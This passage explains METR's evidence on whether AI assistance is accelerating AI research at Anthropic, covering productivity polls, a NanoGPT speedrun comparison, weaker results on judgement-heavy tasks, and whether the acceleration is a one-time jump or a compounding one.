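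METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This alone doesn't rule out a threshold, because compute growing at a constant rate will eventually cross any given level. The argument against a threshold depends on METR's other finding, that the acceleration came mostly from researchers using AI.

Outsiders can't properly check that finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving competitors a "roadmap". The public evidence includes informal polls in which employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight because people answered quickly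 and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The size of the acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. With an earlier set of models, the company estimated it at 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in slope. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster.

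Results on complete research tasks are less dramatic. In July METR compared the cost of human and AI improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave each of six AI models a budget of up to $10,000. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. All six are older than the internal models behind Anthropic's latest scores.

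*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, included longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve exponentially on tasks with answers a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

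These findings are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic, because AI can speed up a project without being able to do all of it. In the simple version of Davidson's model, AI must do at least 29% of the tasks to double the speed of research. This is consistent with METR's interviews, in which staff said most of the benefit came from AI assisting researchers and little from AI working alone.

A doubling is also not yet evidence that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. That would make the slope keep rising, whereas a constant amount of help from AI would steepen the trend once, after which it would stay straight. One year of scores after October 2025 is too little to distinguish the two, especially since METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part at first. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but was not confident about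 this either.

Other developers could provide a better test. If the cause is AI assistance and not a compute threshold, a company's progress should speed up when it starts using a much better AI research assistant, even if it rents the assistant from a competitor and its own training runs stay the same size.
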